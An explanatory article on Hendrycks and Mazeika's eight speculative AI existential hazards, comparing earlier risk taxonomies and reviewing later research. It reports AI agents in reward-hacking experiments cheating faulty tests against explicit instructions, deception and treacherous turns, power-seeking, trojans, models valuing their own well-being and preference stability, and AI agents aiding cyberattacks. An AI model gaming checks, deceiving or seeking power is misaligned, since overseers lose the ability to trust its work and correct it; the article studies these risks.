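# Hendrycks and Mazeika's eight speculative AI hazards and failure modes

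## The 2022 paper and the purpose of its list

Hendrycks and Mazeika's eight speculative hazards and failure modes are ways advanced artificial intelligence might contribute to an existential catastrophe, an event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Dan Hendrycks, then at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mantas Mazeika, of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, released the list in June 2022 in their paper *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. Hendrycks now directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that later renamed and regrouped some of the entries in its public materials.

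The list takes up one paragraph of the paper's main text and an appendix. The rest of the paper is a guide for empirical researchers, who build and test machine-learning models, and the appendices introduce existential risk to researchers new to it. Hendrycks and Mazeika thought that writing on AI safety relied on "a form of inchoate hazard analysis", and they wanted to replace it with the methods engineers use for chemical plants and other dangerous systems. They acknowledged that many people think an AI catastrophe is improbable, but argued that rare, severe events deserve preparation anyway, as the COVID-19 pandemic had just shown.

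### Definitions and the risk equation

In the paper, a hazard is a source of danger with the potential to harm, such as a leaking pipe. A threat is a hazard with intent to exploit a vulnerability, such as a burglar. A failure mode is a particular way a system might fail. An existential risk, or x-risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case, but the definition also covers a future in which people survive under a regime they can never remove. Some of the eight hazards might kill nobody and are on the list only because the definition is this broad.

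Hendrycks and Mazeika break down the risk from any one hazard like this:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

"Hazard" here means how severe and widespread the hazard is. Exposure is the extent to which people, property or systems come into contact with it, and vulnerability is their susceptibility to damage. The "×" means only that the factors interact, so the equation can't be used to calculate a numerical risk.

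The owner of a chemical plant that might leak can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, reduce exposure by building far from populated areas, and reduce vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing. AI safety research addresses the same three factors. Robustness research lowers vulnerability by helping systems withstand attacks and unusual situations. Monitoring lowers exposure by catching misuse or hidden capabilities early. Alignment research tries to make the AI system itself less hazardous, for instance by giving it better goals. Systemic safety, which concerns the institutions and software around the system, can lower all three.

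The paper then extends the equation by dividing by a fourth term, the ability to cope with an accident or recover from it. If people lost control of a very capable AI system, that ability might be zero. Existential catastrophes are also permanent by definition, and Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that the risk of them is "limitlessly great". This step is weak because a formula whose signs stand only for interaction cannot produce an infinite quantity. If it could, every existential risk would be infinite, and the equation could not help in choosing between them.

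Their measure of reliability is more useful for comparisons. An event whose probability of success is *p* has *k* "nines" of reliability, where *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*). A 90% chance of success is one nine, and 99.99% is four. If existential catastrophes strike at random at a constant average rate (a Poisson process, which Hendrycks and Mazeika admit is a simplification), each additional nine makes permanent failure ten times less likely and the average lifetime of civilization ten times longer. Partial improvements therefore stay valuable however many have come before. This is also why Hendrycks and Mazeika have little patience with attempts to design an AI system that is perfectly safe in theory.

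### The eight hazards

| Hazard | In one line |
|---|---|
| Weaponization | States or rogue actors use AI as a weapon, or to make weapons. |
| Enfeeblement | Humanity hands important functions to machines and loses its know-how and self-government. |
| Eroded epistemics | AI-made misinformation or persuasion weakens a society's ability to reason and agree on facts. |
| Proxy misspecification | An AI system pursues a measurable objective that departs from what people value. |
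| Value lock-in | One group entrenches its values for good, or society sticks in a bad equilibrium. |
| Emergent functionality | Capabilities or goals appear in a system that its designers did not anticipate. |
| Deception | A system causes false beliefs in others because doing so helps it achieve its goals. |
| Power-seeking | A system acquires and keeps resources, options or influence because they help with almost any goal. |

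Hendrycks and Mazeika call these hazards "speculative", and also "commonplace concepts in AI x-risk discussions". They collected ideas already in circulation rather than deriving the eight from a principle, and they don't argue that the entries are separate from one another. Some entries overlap. A power-seeking system has a reason to pretend to be aligned, which is deception, and one of the goals that might emerge unplanned is self-preservation, which is close to power-seeking. The entries also differ in kind, though the paper lists them all under one heading, "Speculative Hazards and Failure Modes", without sorting them: weaponization is something people do with AI, deception is something an AI system does, and value lock-in is a state the world could end up in.

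Hendrycks and Mazeika give no probability for any entry, so a reader cannot tell whether they feared enfeeblement more than power-seeking, or by how much. They mention only that some estimates put the overall existential risk from AI over the next century at a single-digit percentage.

Hendrycks and Mazeika did not intend the list of eight to be complete. One of the paper's appendices introduces the X-Risk Sheet, a form of 15 questions on which researchers explain how their own work affects existential risk. The second question asks which hazards, vulnerabilities or failure modes the work directly reduces, and its guidance lists 21 examples, followed by "and so on". It then adds six abstract hazards, such as feedback loops and unknown unknowns. Some of the 21 subdivide the eight. For example, value lock-in and "AI-enabled unshakable totalitarianism" are separate entries. Others, such as AI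 systems that collude, hack or spread backup copies of themselves, have no entry of their own among the eight.

### What the list was for

A caption in the paper describes the eight hazards and failure modes as concerns "that empirical research can make less likely". Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted to give researchers reasons to choose some projects over others. One appendix therefore describes twelve research problems, and its section B.13 lists the problems that are relevant to each hazard.

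Honest AI is the main research area that addresses deception. It aims to find out what a model believes, perhaps by examining its internal representations, and to build models that assert only what they believe. If it worked, operators could ask a system about its plans and trust the answer, or notice when its output contradicted its internal state. Either would help against a "treacherous turn", in which a system that has feigned cooperation openly defies its operators once they can no longer stop it. The paper also recommends studying trojans, which are hidden behaviors planted in a model and activated by a secret trigger. A trojan resembles a small-scale treacherous turn and can exist in today's models. It is uncertain whether methods that find planted behavior would also find behavior that arose by itself.

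The paper pairs power-seeking with power aversion, which means training models to avoid gaining more power than a task requires. One model might predict how much power a task requires, and a penalty in training might then discourage another model from exceeding it. Thomas Woodside and Hendrycks discussed the same proposal in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (2022), and wrote that "just a handful" of people were then working on it. They also listed an objection that no technique can resolve: without international coordination, a military would hardly want a system that limits its own power.

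The proposed research does least to address weaponization. Better cyberdefense and better forecasting for political leaders might make conflict less likely and so reduce demand for AI weapons. Anomaly detection, which flags events unlike anything in a model's training data, might pick up suspicious shipments of weapons components. But Hendrycks and Mazeika concede that "none of these areas decisively solve the problem". They write that policy work could also help, but leave it outside the paper's scope. They might also have conceded that research doesn't decisively solve enfeeblement. The three research problems they match to it would mostly change what AI systems aim at, but they describe its cause as organizations voluntarily handing over control to keep up with a faster world.

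Five completed X-Risk Sheets show how a researcher might use the list. One covers a method that improves anomaly detectors by training them on varied examples of unusual data. Hendrycks and Mazeika credit the method with helping to detect misuse and emergent behavior. They note that better detectors could also strengthen totalitarian regimes and so increase the risk of value lock-in, but judge that the benefits outweigh this. In another sheet, they worry that removing trojans might lead militaries to trust AI more and so weaponize it sooner. In the second half of the form, researchers assess whether their work also speeds up AI capabilities in general, since an advance that makes models both safer and more powerful may not reduce the total risk.

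The form's obvious weakness is that researchers fill it in about their own work. Hendrycks and Mazeika co-wrote two of the five papers, and all five sheets are favorable to the research they describe.

### Four earlier classifications

Most of the eight hazards had appeared in earlier classifications that were organized differently. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks by outcome. In a "bang", intelligent life from Earth dies out suddenly. In a "crunch", human life continues but never develops into something more advanced. In a "shriek", an advanced civilization realizes only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In a "whimper", an advanced civilization gradually loses what people value. The categories cover AI along with nuclear war, asteroids and engineered diseases.

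Two of the eight are already recognizable in Bostrom's classification. He imagines a superintelligence that is given a mathematical problem and turns the solar system's matter into a calculating device, killing the person who asked, which is an extreme form of proxy misspecification. He also describes a stable world government that permanently blocks progress, and a small group that controls the first superintelligence and imposes its own values. Both are close to value lock-in. The weapons he discusses are nuclear arsenals, nanotechnology and viruses, but not as products of AI. The classification does not cover deception by AI, eroded epistemics or enfeeblement through AI. Because it sorts risks by outcome, it can also put a single cause in two categories. Badly programmed superintelligence, for example, can be a bang or a shriek, depending on what it leaves behind. Bostrom was bolder about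 probability than Hendrycks and Mazeika. He ranked the bangs roughly by likelihood and thought it misguided to put the overall chance of existential disaster below 25%.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) covers only accidents and classifies them by where the design process went wrong. The designer may have specified the wrong objective, which leads to harmful side effects or "reward hacking". The designer may have the right objective but lack the resources to evaluate it often. Or the system may have the right objective but still act badly because it explores dangerously while learning or meets conditions unlike those in its training. In the paper's running example, an office-cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might hack its reward by disabling its own vision.

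Hendrycks and Mazeika put reward hacking under proxy misspecification. A proposal to penalize a robot's potential influence over its surroundings comes close to power-seeking, but Amodei and colleagues treat influence as a source of accidental damage, as when a robot carries a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. Their five problems don't include deception or emergent functionality, and because they are limited to accidents, they also leave out weaponization, enfeeblement, eroded epistemics and value lock-in. Amodei and colleagues deliberately avoided superintelligence because they thought extreme scenarios could make the discussion needlessly speculative and imprecise.

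At the time, people usually discussed AI risk under two headings, accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, added a third, structure: the incentives and surroundings that shape AI and are shaped by it. They point to Uber's fatal self-driving car crash of 2018. The car detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking, under pressure to make the vehicle look good. Nobody misused the car, and a purely technical account of the accident would leave out the reason for it.

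This scheme covers the social hazards better than the two before it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss drones, autonomous weapons and the stability of nuclear deterrence, which fall under weaponization, and faked audio and video, which are part of eroded epistemics. They also count labor displacement, a step toward enfeeblement, as a structural harm. But they do not discuss value lock-in as such, or AI systems that deceive people or seek power. Proxy misspecification and emergent functionality would both count as accidents, but they discuss neither separately.

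The closest forerunner is *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, in which Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) sorted the field by research task. Hendrycks and Mazeika took over its four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues also give an early version of the risk equation, using a wet floor as the example instead of the 2022 paper's chemical plant. They discuss proxy gaming, emergent capabilities and deception, and briefly mention weapons and the possibility that systems might unintentionally acquire power-seeking as a goal. Their work on epistemics concerns the judgment of political and military leaders, while the 2022 hazard concerns a whole society. They do not name value lock-in or enfeeblement, although they warn that people may defer too much to models and cede control. In an appendix, they use the term "permanent catastrophes"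 where Hendrycks and Mazeika use "existential risk".

The wording was deliberate, because the 2021 paper addressed academics. Woodside and Hendrycks explained in their forum post that many of them "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". In the post, they present much of the same research with existential risk as the stated reason for doing it. Hendrycks had also argued in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field, that safety depends on many small improvements, more than a few specialists in existential risk could supply. On that view, the field had to attract researchers who cared mainly about nearer-term problems.

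This explains the silence about existential risk in 2021 better than the open discussion of it in 2022. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* came out only nine months later and was also for machine-learning researchers, and neither the paper nor the post gives a reason to think that these researchers had become more receptive by then. The presentation did change. The paper discusses existential risk openly, but as one more rare and severe risk of the kind that engineers already know how to manage.

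## Hazards from the use of AI: weaponization, enfeeblement, eroded epistemics and value lock-in

Weaponization, enfeeblement, eroded epistemics and value lock-in belong together because all four could arise from AI systems that do exactly what their users want, though Hendrycks and Mazeika do not group them. The harm would come from how people use the systems or how much they come to depend on them. The argument for each hazard in Appendix A of the 2022 paper is a paragraph or two long and skips some steps.

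### Weaponization

In the appendix, Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that the nation with the most intelligent AI systems could gain a strategic advantage, so other nations would find it hard not to build ever more powerful AI weapons. Those weapons could make a major war more likely, for example if an automated retaliation system malfunctioned and the conflict escalated before anyone could stop it. They note that AI programs had already beaten humans at aerial combat, that military leaders had discussed giving AI decisive control over nuclear silos, and that the superpowers had declined to sign agreements banning autonomous weapons.

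The premise that states cannot risk abstaining from AI weapons is doubtful. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defenses, although each feared the other would gain an advantage, and the treaty lasted thirty years. But each side could look for the other's launch sites with satellites, which cannot count copies of a computer program. Abstaining from AI weapons is possible, but a state would have more trouble checking that its rivals had abstained too. Hendrycks and Mazeika claim only that abstaining "may be challenging", which seems right.

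As evidence, the paper's appendix wrongly credits AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, with discovering new chemical weapons. The study it cites, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, used a different model, one designed for drug discovery. That model only predicted molecules, which is much less than making a weapon. The main text cites the same study and correctly calls the technology "ML-based drug discovery".

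The argument about rogue actors would hold even if every superpower renounced AI weapons. It assumes that powerful AI will be easy to obtain, since a thief can copy a program far more easily than a warhead. It also assumes that at least one person with access will want to cause mass harm, and that one such person is enough. If each of *n* actors has an independent probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given period, the probability that at least one of them does so is

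1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, the chance that at least one actor succeeds is 63%, even though any particular actor would almost certainly fail. This calculation assumes that the actors succeed or fail independently. If they all relied on the same tool, and it worked either for all of them or for none, the chance would be 0.1%. Real attackers fall somewhere in between, because they share tools and face similar defenses.

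The formula also takes *p* as given, which is the weakest part of the argument. An actor must want a catastrophe, be able to cause one and get past defenders who also have AI. So far, the evidence from cybercrime shows more people becoming capable of ordinary attacks. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes a ransomware attack in which an AI agent rewrote its attack code in 31 seconds and carried on. A specialist at the security firm Sysdig said that someone with no ransomware skills could potentially do the same. But the agent may have made up the bitcoin address for the ransom, and it did not encrypt the data in a recoverable way.

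In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attacks caused outages and compromised systems in several sectors. None of them was novel, but the attackers exploited known weaknesses faster, more persistently and at low cost. In one case, an attacker chose a healthcare organization in Argentina and asked a model to find a way in, which it did in 90 minutes. The NCSC thought good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

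The agency was less reassuring about the near future. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that David Chismon, one of its chief technology officers, expected AI to help attackers more than defenders at first, because autonomous defenses were not yet mature enough to rely on. The attacks are "noisy" and so easy to detect, but the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier. In December it published another warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. This evidence supports a larger *n*. It tells us much less about whether a single attacker could cause harm on an existential scale, and doubt that one could is a common objection to this hazard.

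### Enfeeblement

Hendrycks and Mazeika assume that AI will do more and more human work faster and more cheaply. In their scenario, organizations hand over control to AI to keep up, displaced workers struggle to return to work, and people have little reason to acquire knowledge or skills. As a result, humanity has less control over its future.

This argument combines a claim about lost skill with a claim about lost control, and either could be true without the other. Most people in rich countries can't grow their own food, but they vote for the governments that regulate farming. A population could also remain highly educated while machines made all the important decisions.

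The best-known evidence for lost skill comes from colonoscopy, where AI systems highlight possible growths on the doctor's screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers, comparing colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the centers introduced it with those in the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The study was not randomized, so differences in the patients or the season might explain part of the drop.

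A Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more in 29.7% of procedures before using AI and in 30.0% after they stopped using it. Among the experienced doctors, who most resemble those in Poland, the rate fell from 28.3% to 27.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

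The trials measured different things, so they do not directly contradict each other. The Polish estimate was that the odds of finding an adenoma fell to 0.69 times their earlier level, after adjusting for other factors. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the plausible range for the odds of finding a polyp was 0.76 to 1.12 times the earlier level, so a decline as large as the Polish estimate looks unlikely there. By contrast, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a small Polish study of six doctors, found that those who had trained with AI later performed better on their own.

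Deskilling is therefore possible, but the evidence for it is thin even in the field where researchers have studied it most. The enfeeblement described in the appendix would also require far more than a dip in performance over a few months. People would have to stop learning important skills altogether, with no one left to teach those skills.

People could lose control to AI even without becoming less skilled, as Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI could fill those roles, companies and governments would have less reason to respond to what people want. These effects could reinforce each other. For example, companies that no longer need many workers could use their wealth to influence the law. This could happen without an AI system rebelling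 or any single breakthrough. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be an existential catastrophe, because people might never regain their influence.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar scenario as a chain of events, in which widespread use of AI drives people out of paid work until they cannot afford basic necessities. A government could prevent this poverty by paying everyone an income, but that would leave the problem of control unsolved, because people would then depend on the government's continued goodwill.

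*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such scenarios including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, points out that both assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. But if the loss is gradual, people can still vote, strike and organize while it happens, and they might use that power to slow AI down. The obvious reply is that competition would discourage them, since a country that slowed down could fall behind one that didn't. The argument then depends on the same claim as the argument about AI weapons, that rivals cannot coordinate.

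The premise that AI will do ever more work is easier to test. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects that human professionals had completed in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken the professional more than 11.5 hours. The researchers gave AI agents the same instructions and files that the professional had worked from. For each project, three human evaluators then decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's.

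In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Many submissions were incomplete or corrupt, and some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. But newer models generally did better than older ones, and AI has advanced since then. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. Anthropic chose which successes to report, so they show that AI can now do some demanding projects, but not how often it succeeds.

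The index also bears on whether displaced workers could find new jobs. When calculators replaced people who did sums for a living, those people could learn work that calculators couldn't do. Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI system able to do all current remote work would probably have general skills, and could learn the new jobs too. They exclude projects that involve talking to clients or working in a team, so even a perfect score would not mean that AI could do every remote job. The index also doesn't measure how much control people keep. A client who gives a floor plan to an AI system instead of an architect still decides whether to build the house. The weak step in the enfeeblement argument is from delegating tasks to delegating decisions that nobody can take back.

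### Eroded epistemics

In the appendix, Hendrycks and Mazeika expect AI to damage public reasoning in two ways. States and political parties could use it to run disinformation campaigns tailored to each person, and AI could generate arguments that "invoke primal human responses and inflame crowds". Hendrycks and Mazeika fear that people would become more radical, that groups would make worse decisions and that a society might lose its shared sense of what is real.

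Later experiments leave little doubt that chatbots can persuade, though not mainly in these ways. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on almost 77,000 people in the UK. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to each person mattered less. Packing the conversation with information worked best, but the techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

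In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Participants rated a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and were paid to research them in advance. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat unrelated to politics did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

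The debaters then practiced for about eight hours against the AI that had beaten them, and still lost by 4.1 points. But when the researchers limited the AI to messages as short and as slow as a human's, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Before the limit, it wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54 words. So its advantage came from the volume of information it could supply, not from playing on primal emotions.

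The same ability can correct false beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. A chatbot then responded to those reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later.

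This finding suggests that persuasive AI doesn't have to make people less rational, but it isn't evidence that the hazard is small. Costello, Pennycook and Rand had instructed their chatbot to argue against the conspiracy theories, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite other research in which AI persuaded people to adopt them. A chatbot's effect on people's beliefs depends on the aims of whoever runs it and whether they care about accuracy.

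The appendix gives the least support for its step from effects on individuals to effects on society. In the experiments, researchers paid people to focus on one chatbot arguing for one side. Elsewhere, people can ignore a chatbot, ask another one or talk to their friends, and campaigns on opposite sides might partly cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the more worrying possibility that contests of persuasion could come to depend on who has access to the most powerful AI. If only a few groups had it, their opponents might not be able to offset much of their influence, and eroded epistemics would then become a route to value lock-in.

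### Value lock-in

For value lock-in, Hendrycks and Mazeika reason as follows:

1. The computing power and data needed to build leading AI systems become exponentially more expensive.
2. Fewer and fewer groups can therefore build the most powerful systems, and fewer people have access to them.
3. Those in control use the systems to enforce their values, for instance through surveillance and censorship.
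4. Nobody can remove them, especially if society has come to depend on their AI.

High costs may well limit who can train a leading model, but they do not determine who can use it afterwards. A company can sell access to millions of people, or release the model's "weights", the numbers that training produces, for anyone to download and run. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe AI as easy to copy when they discuss weaponization, yet they expect it to be available to fewer people when they discuss lock-in. Both could be true if only a few people or organizations control the newest systems while older ones spread. But those few would need to keep their lead, and the appendix does not explain how they would do so.

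Permanent control also requires much more than concentrated control. Powerful regimes have often fallen because officials stopped cooperating or soldiers refused to shoot. AI could remove that risk by doing their work, which is why enfeeblement would make lock-in more plausible. It might also help a regime find its opponents before they organize. Even so, the regime would have to survive rivalries between its own leaders and unforeseeable changes for as long as humanity might otherwise have lasted.

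Hendrycks and Mazeika give a further reason for thinking lock-in would be a loss. They suggest that many groups with different goals might arrive at better goals by working together, and cite an encyclopedia article on jury theorems. These theorems describe when a majority is more likely to be right than a single person. If each of three independent judges is right with probability *p*, the probability that at least two are right is

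*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

Three judges who are each right 60% of the time reach a correct majority 64.8% of the time, and 101 such judges do so about 98% of the time. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, three judges reach a correct majority just 35.2% of the time, and adding more lowers that figure. Under the theorem, larger groups do better only if their members are right more than half the time.

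It also assumes that there is a correct answer, which people dispute for questions about values, and that the judges make their mistakes independently. If millions of people took their opinions from the same chatbot, they would count as far fewer independent judges. The jury theorems therefore offer only weak support for involving many groups. A better argument is that any group, even a majority, might be wrong, and lock-in would prevent later generations from correcting the mistake. This argument doesn't depend on an estimate of how often people are right.

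### The conflict between lock-in and weaponization

The simplest remedy for value lock-in is to give more people access to powerful AI, so that no group has a monopoly. But this increases the number of potential rogue actors. In the earlier example, raising *n* from 1,000 to 5,000 raises the probability of a catastrophe from 63% to more than 99%, while cutting *n* to 100 reduces it to about 10%. Restricting access that tightly would leave powerful AI to a small group, which is the starting point of the argument that values could be locked in. Hendrycks and Mazeika do not discuss this conflict in the appendix, but Hendrycks does in section 8.3 of his textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), which covers whether a small group should control advanced AI or the public should have wide access to it.

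The conflict is less severe if wide access also helps defenders, because more people could then find and fix weaknesses, and each attacker would be less likely to succeed. If *p* fell to a tenth, the risk from 5,000 actors would be about 39%, lower than the earlier risk from 1,000. Such a drop seems more realistic for cyberattacks, where defenders can update software quickly, than for biological weapons, where they may have to develop and distribute a vaccine.

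Companies have also tried to separate access to AI from access to its most dangerous abilities. Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two versions. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Claude Mythos 5.2. This arrangement lets far more people benefit from the model than if Anthropic kept it to itself, while most rogue actors still face the safeguards. But a private company decides who qualifies for Mythos, so some concern about concentrated control remains.

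Such restrictions also work only while attackers lack a good alternative, and by late 2026 they had one, at least for ordinary cybercrime. The NCSC found attackers using "cheap, capable open models", whose weights anyone can download, or buying access to closed models from illegal resellers. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference that older open models such as China's DeepSeek were good enough for many attackers and that their safeguards were "easy to overcome", CyberScoop reported. Keeping the newest models closed can give defenders time to prepare, but many of these attacks succeeded because organizations had left known weaknesses unfixed.

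## Hazards from the systems themselves: proxy misspecification, emergent functionality, deception and power-seeking

The other four hazards could arise even if everyone who used AI meant well. They are easy to confuse because one system could show all of them. For example, a video service might build a recommendation system to maximize the hours people spend watching. The designers' mistake in choosing hours as the goal would be proxy misspecification. An unplanned ability to make its own videos would be emergent functionality. Hiding complaints from auditors would be deception, and getting itself installed on more devices would be power-seeking. A system with a well-chosen goal might still deceive people or seek power if that helped it reach the goal.

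### Proxy misspecification

In the appendix, Hendrycks and Mazeika argue from three premises:

1. Goal-directed AI systems need objectives that someone can measure.
2. Human values are hard to measure, so by default designers will use simpler stand-ins, such as watch time or clicks.
3. A sufficiently powerful system could push a stand-in to an extreme, with results that might be catastrophic.

A proxy can work well for a long time before it fails. Suppose that watching for *t* hours a day is worth *t* − *t*²/4 to the viewer, while the system maximizes *t*. Two hours are worth 1, the most the viewer can get. Four hours are worth nothing, and five are worth −1.25. Watch time and value rise together up to two hours, so a company testing a weak system that held people's attention for an hour or two would conclude that watch time was a good measure. A more capable system that held their attention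 past two hours would increase watch time but reduce its value to the viewer.

The viewer's loss is limited, though, because people can watch for only so many hours a day and the company can change the objective when customers complain. A system like this could cause a catastrophe only if it controlled something much more important than videos and people couldn't correct it. The appendix assumes both when it refers to a "sufficiently powerful AI". Developers can also use richer measures than clicks, and they now train language models partly on people's judgments of their answers. But approval is also a proxy, since people sometimes approve of wrong answers.

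In programming tasks, researchers can control exactly how the measure differs from the real task. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents problems in which one of the visible tests was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could pass only by cheating, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer required by the faulty test. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents in all.

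When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid found that the higher rate came from a single sentence telling teams that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Thirty of 68 lone agents cheated when given that sentence, and 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated without it.

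Cheating then spread. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats did not stop this. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

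The agents could see the rule, so a lack of instructions does not explain why they cheated. They may have assumed that whatever the automated check accepted was allowed, as many of them wrote in their reasoning, or they may have copied code that worked. In either case, the check influenced their behavior more than the written rule did.

These results don't show that every system will behave this way. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and the first 14 used a single OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The habit also carried over unevenly to new problems. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they stayed in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the gap shrank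 to 39% against 32%. On the second problem in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. As a better measure, Vaid recommends accepting code only after it has also passed hidden tests.

### Emergent functionality

Emergent functionality combines a claim about capabilities with a claim about goals. The capabilities claim is that AI systems can acquire abilities their designers did not anticipate, and that operators cannot safely control abilities they don't know about. Operators may discover a dangerous ability only after releasing the system, when the harm could be irreversible. Unlike proxy misspecification, this could happen even if the system's objective were perfect.

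Researchers disagree about how sudden new abilities are. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many apparent jumps came from the way researchers scored the models. For example, if a model must give a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. Counting only fully correct answers therefore makes gradual progress on individual digits look like a sudden leap.

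Zhengxiao Du and colleagues replied in 2024 with tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their general skill at predicting text passed a threshold, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Scoring therefore explains some of the jumps but probably not all. The hazard can remain even where scoring does explain a jump, because Hendrycks and Mazeika are concerned with unanticipated abilities, and a gradual improvement can surprise people who weren't measuring it or didn't know what level of performance would be enough. Users also need the whole answer to be right, since a program with one wrong line may not run.

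The appendix describes two ways goals could emerge. First, Hendrycks and Mazeika say that goals such as self-preservation "often emerge" in complex adaptive systems, which they support with a citation but no example. Second, they describe "intrasystem goals". An agent might break a difficult goal into subgoals and give them to different parts of itself or to other agents, which could then pursue them at the expense of the whole. Hendrycks and Mazeika compare this to a bureaucratic department that gains power and steers a company away from its original purpose. This failure could occur even if the overall objective is correct, but it closely resembles proxy misspecification because each subgoal is a proxy for part of that objective.

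Mazeika and Hendrycks later looked for unplanned values in real models. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They presented 23 language models with pairs of outcomes, asked which each model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They then fitted a statistical model in which each outcome has an average value μ and a spread σ, and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

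Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the gap between the averages equals the combined spread below the line, for instance, the model should choose *x* 84% of the time. The better this formula predicts a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

Larger models had more coherent preferences. The largest preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* less than 1% of the time, and in answers to open-ended questions, they named the option with their highest fitted value more than 60% of the time. By the researchers' calculation, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models also tended to place less value on futures in which their preferences had changed, although Mazeika and colleagues stress that this does not mean the models resist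 retraining.

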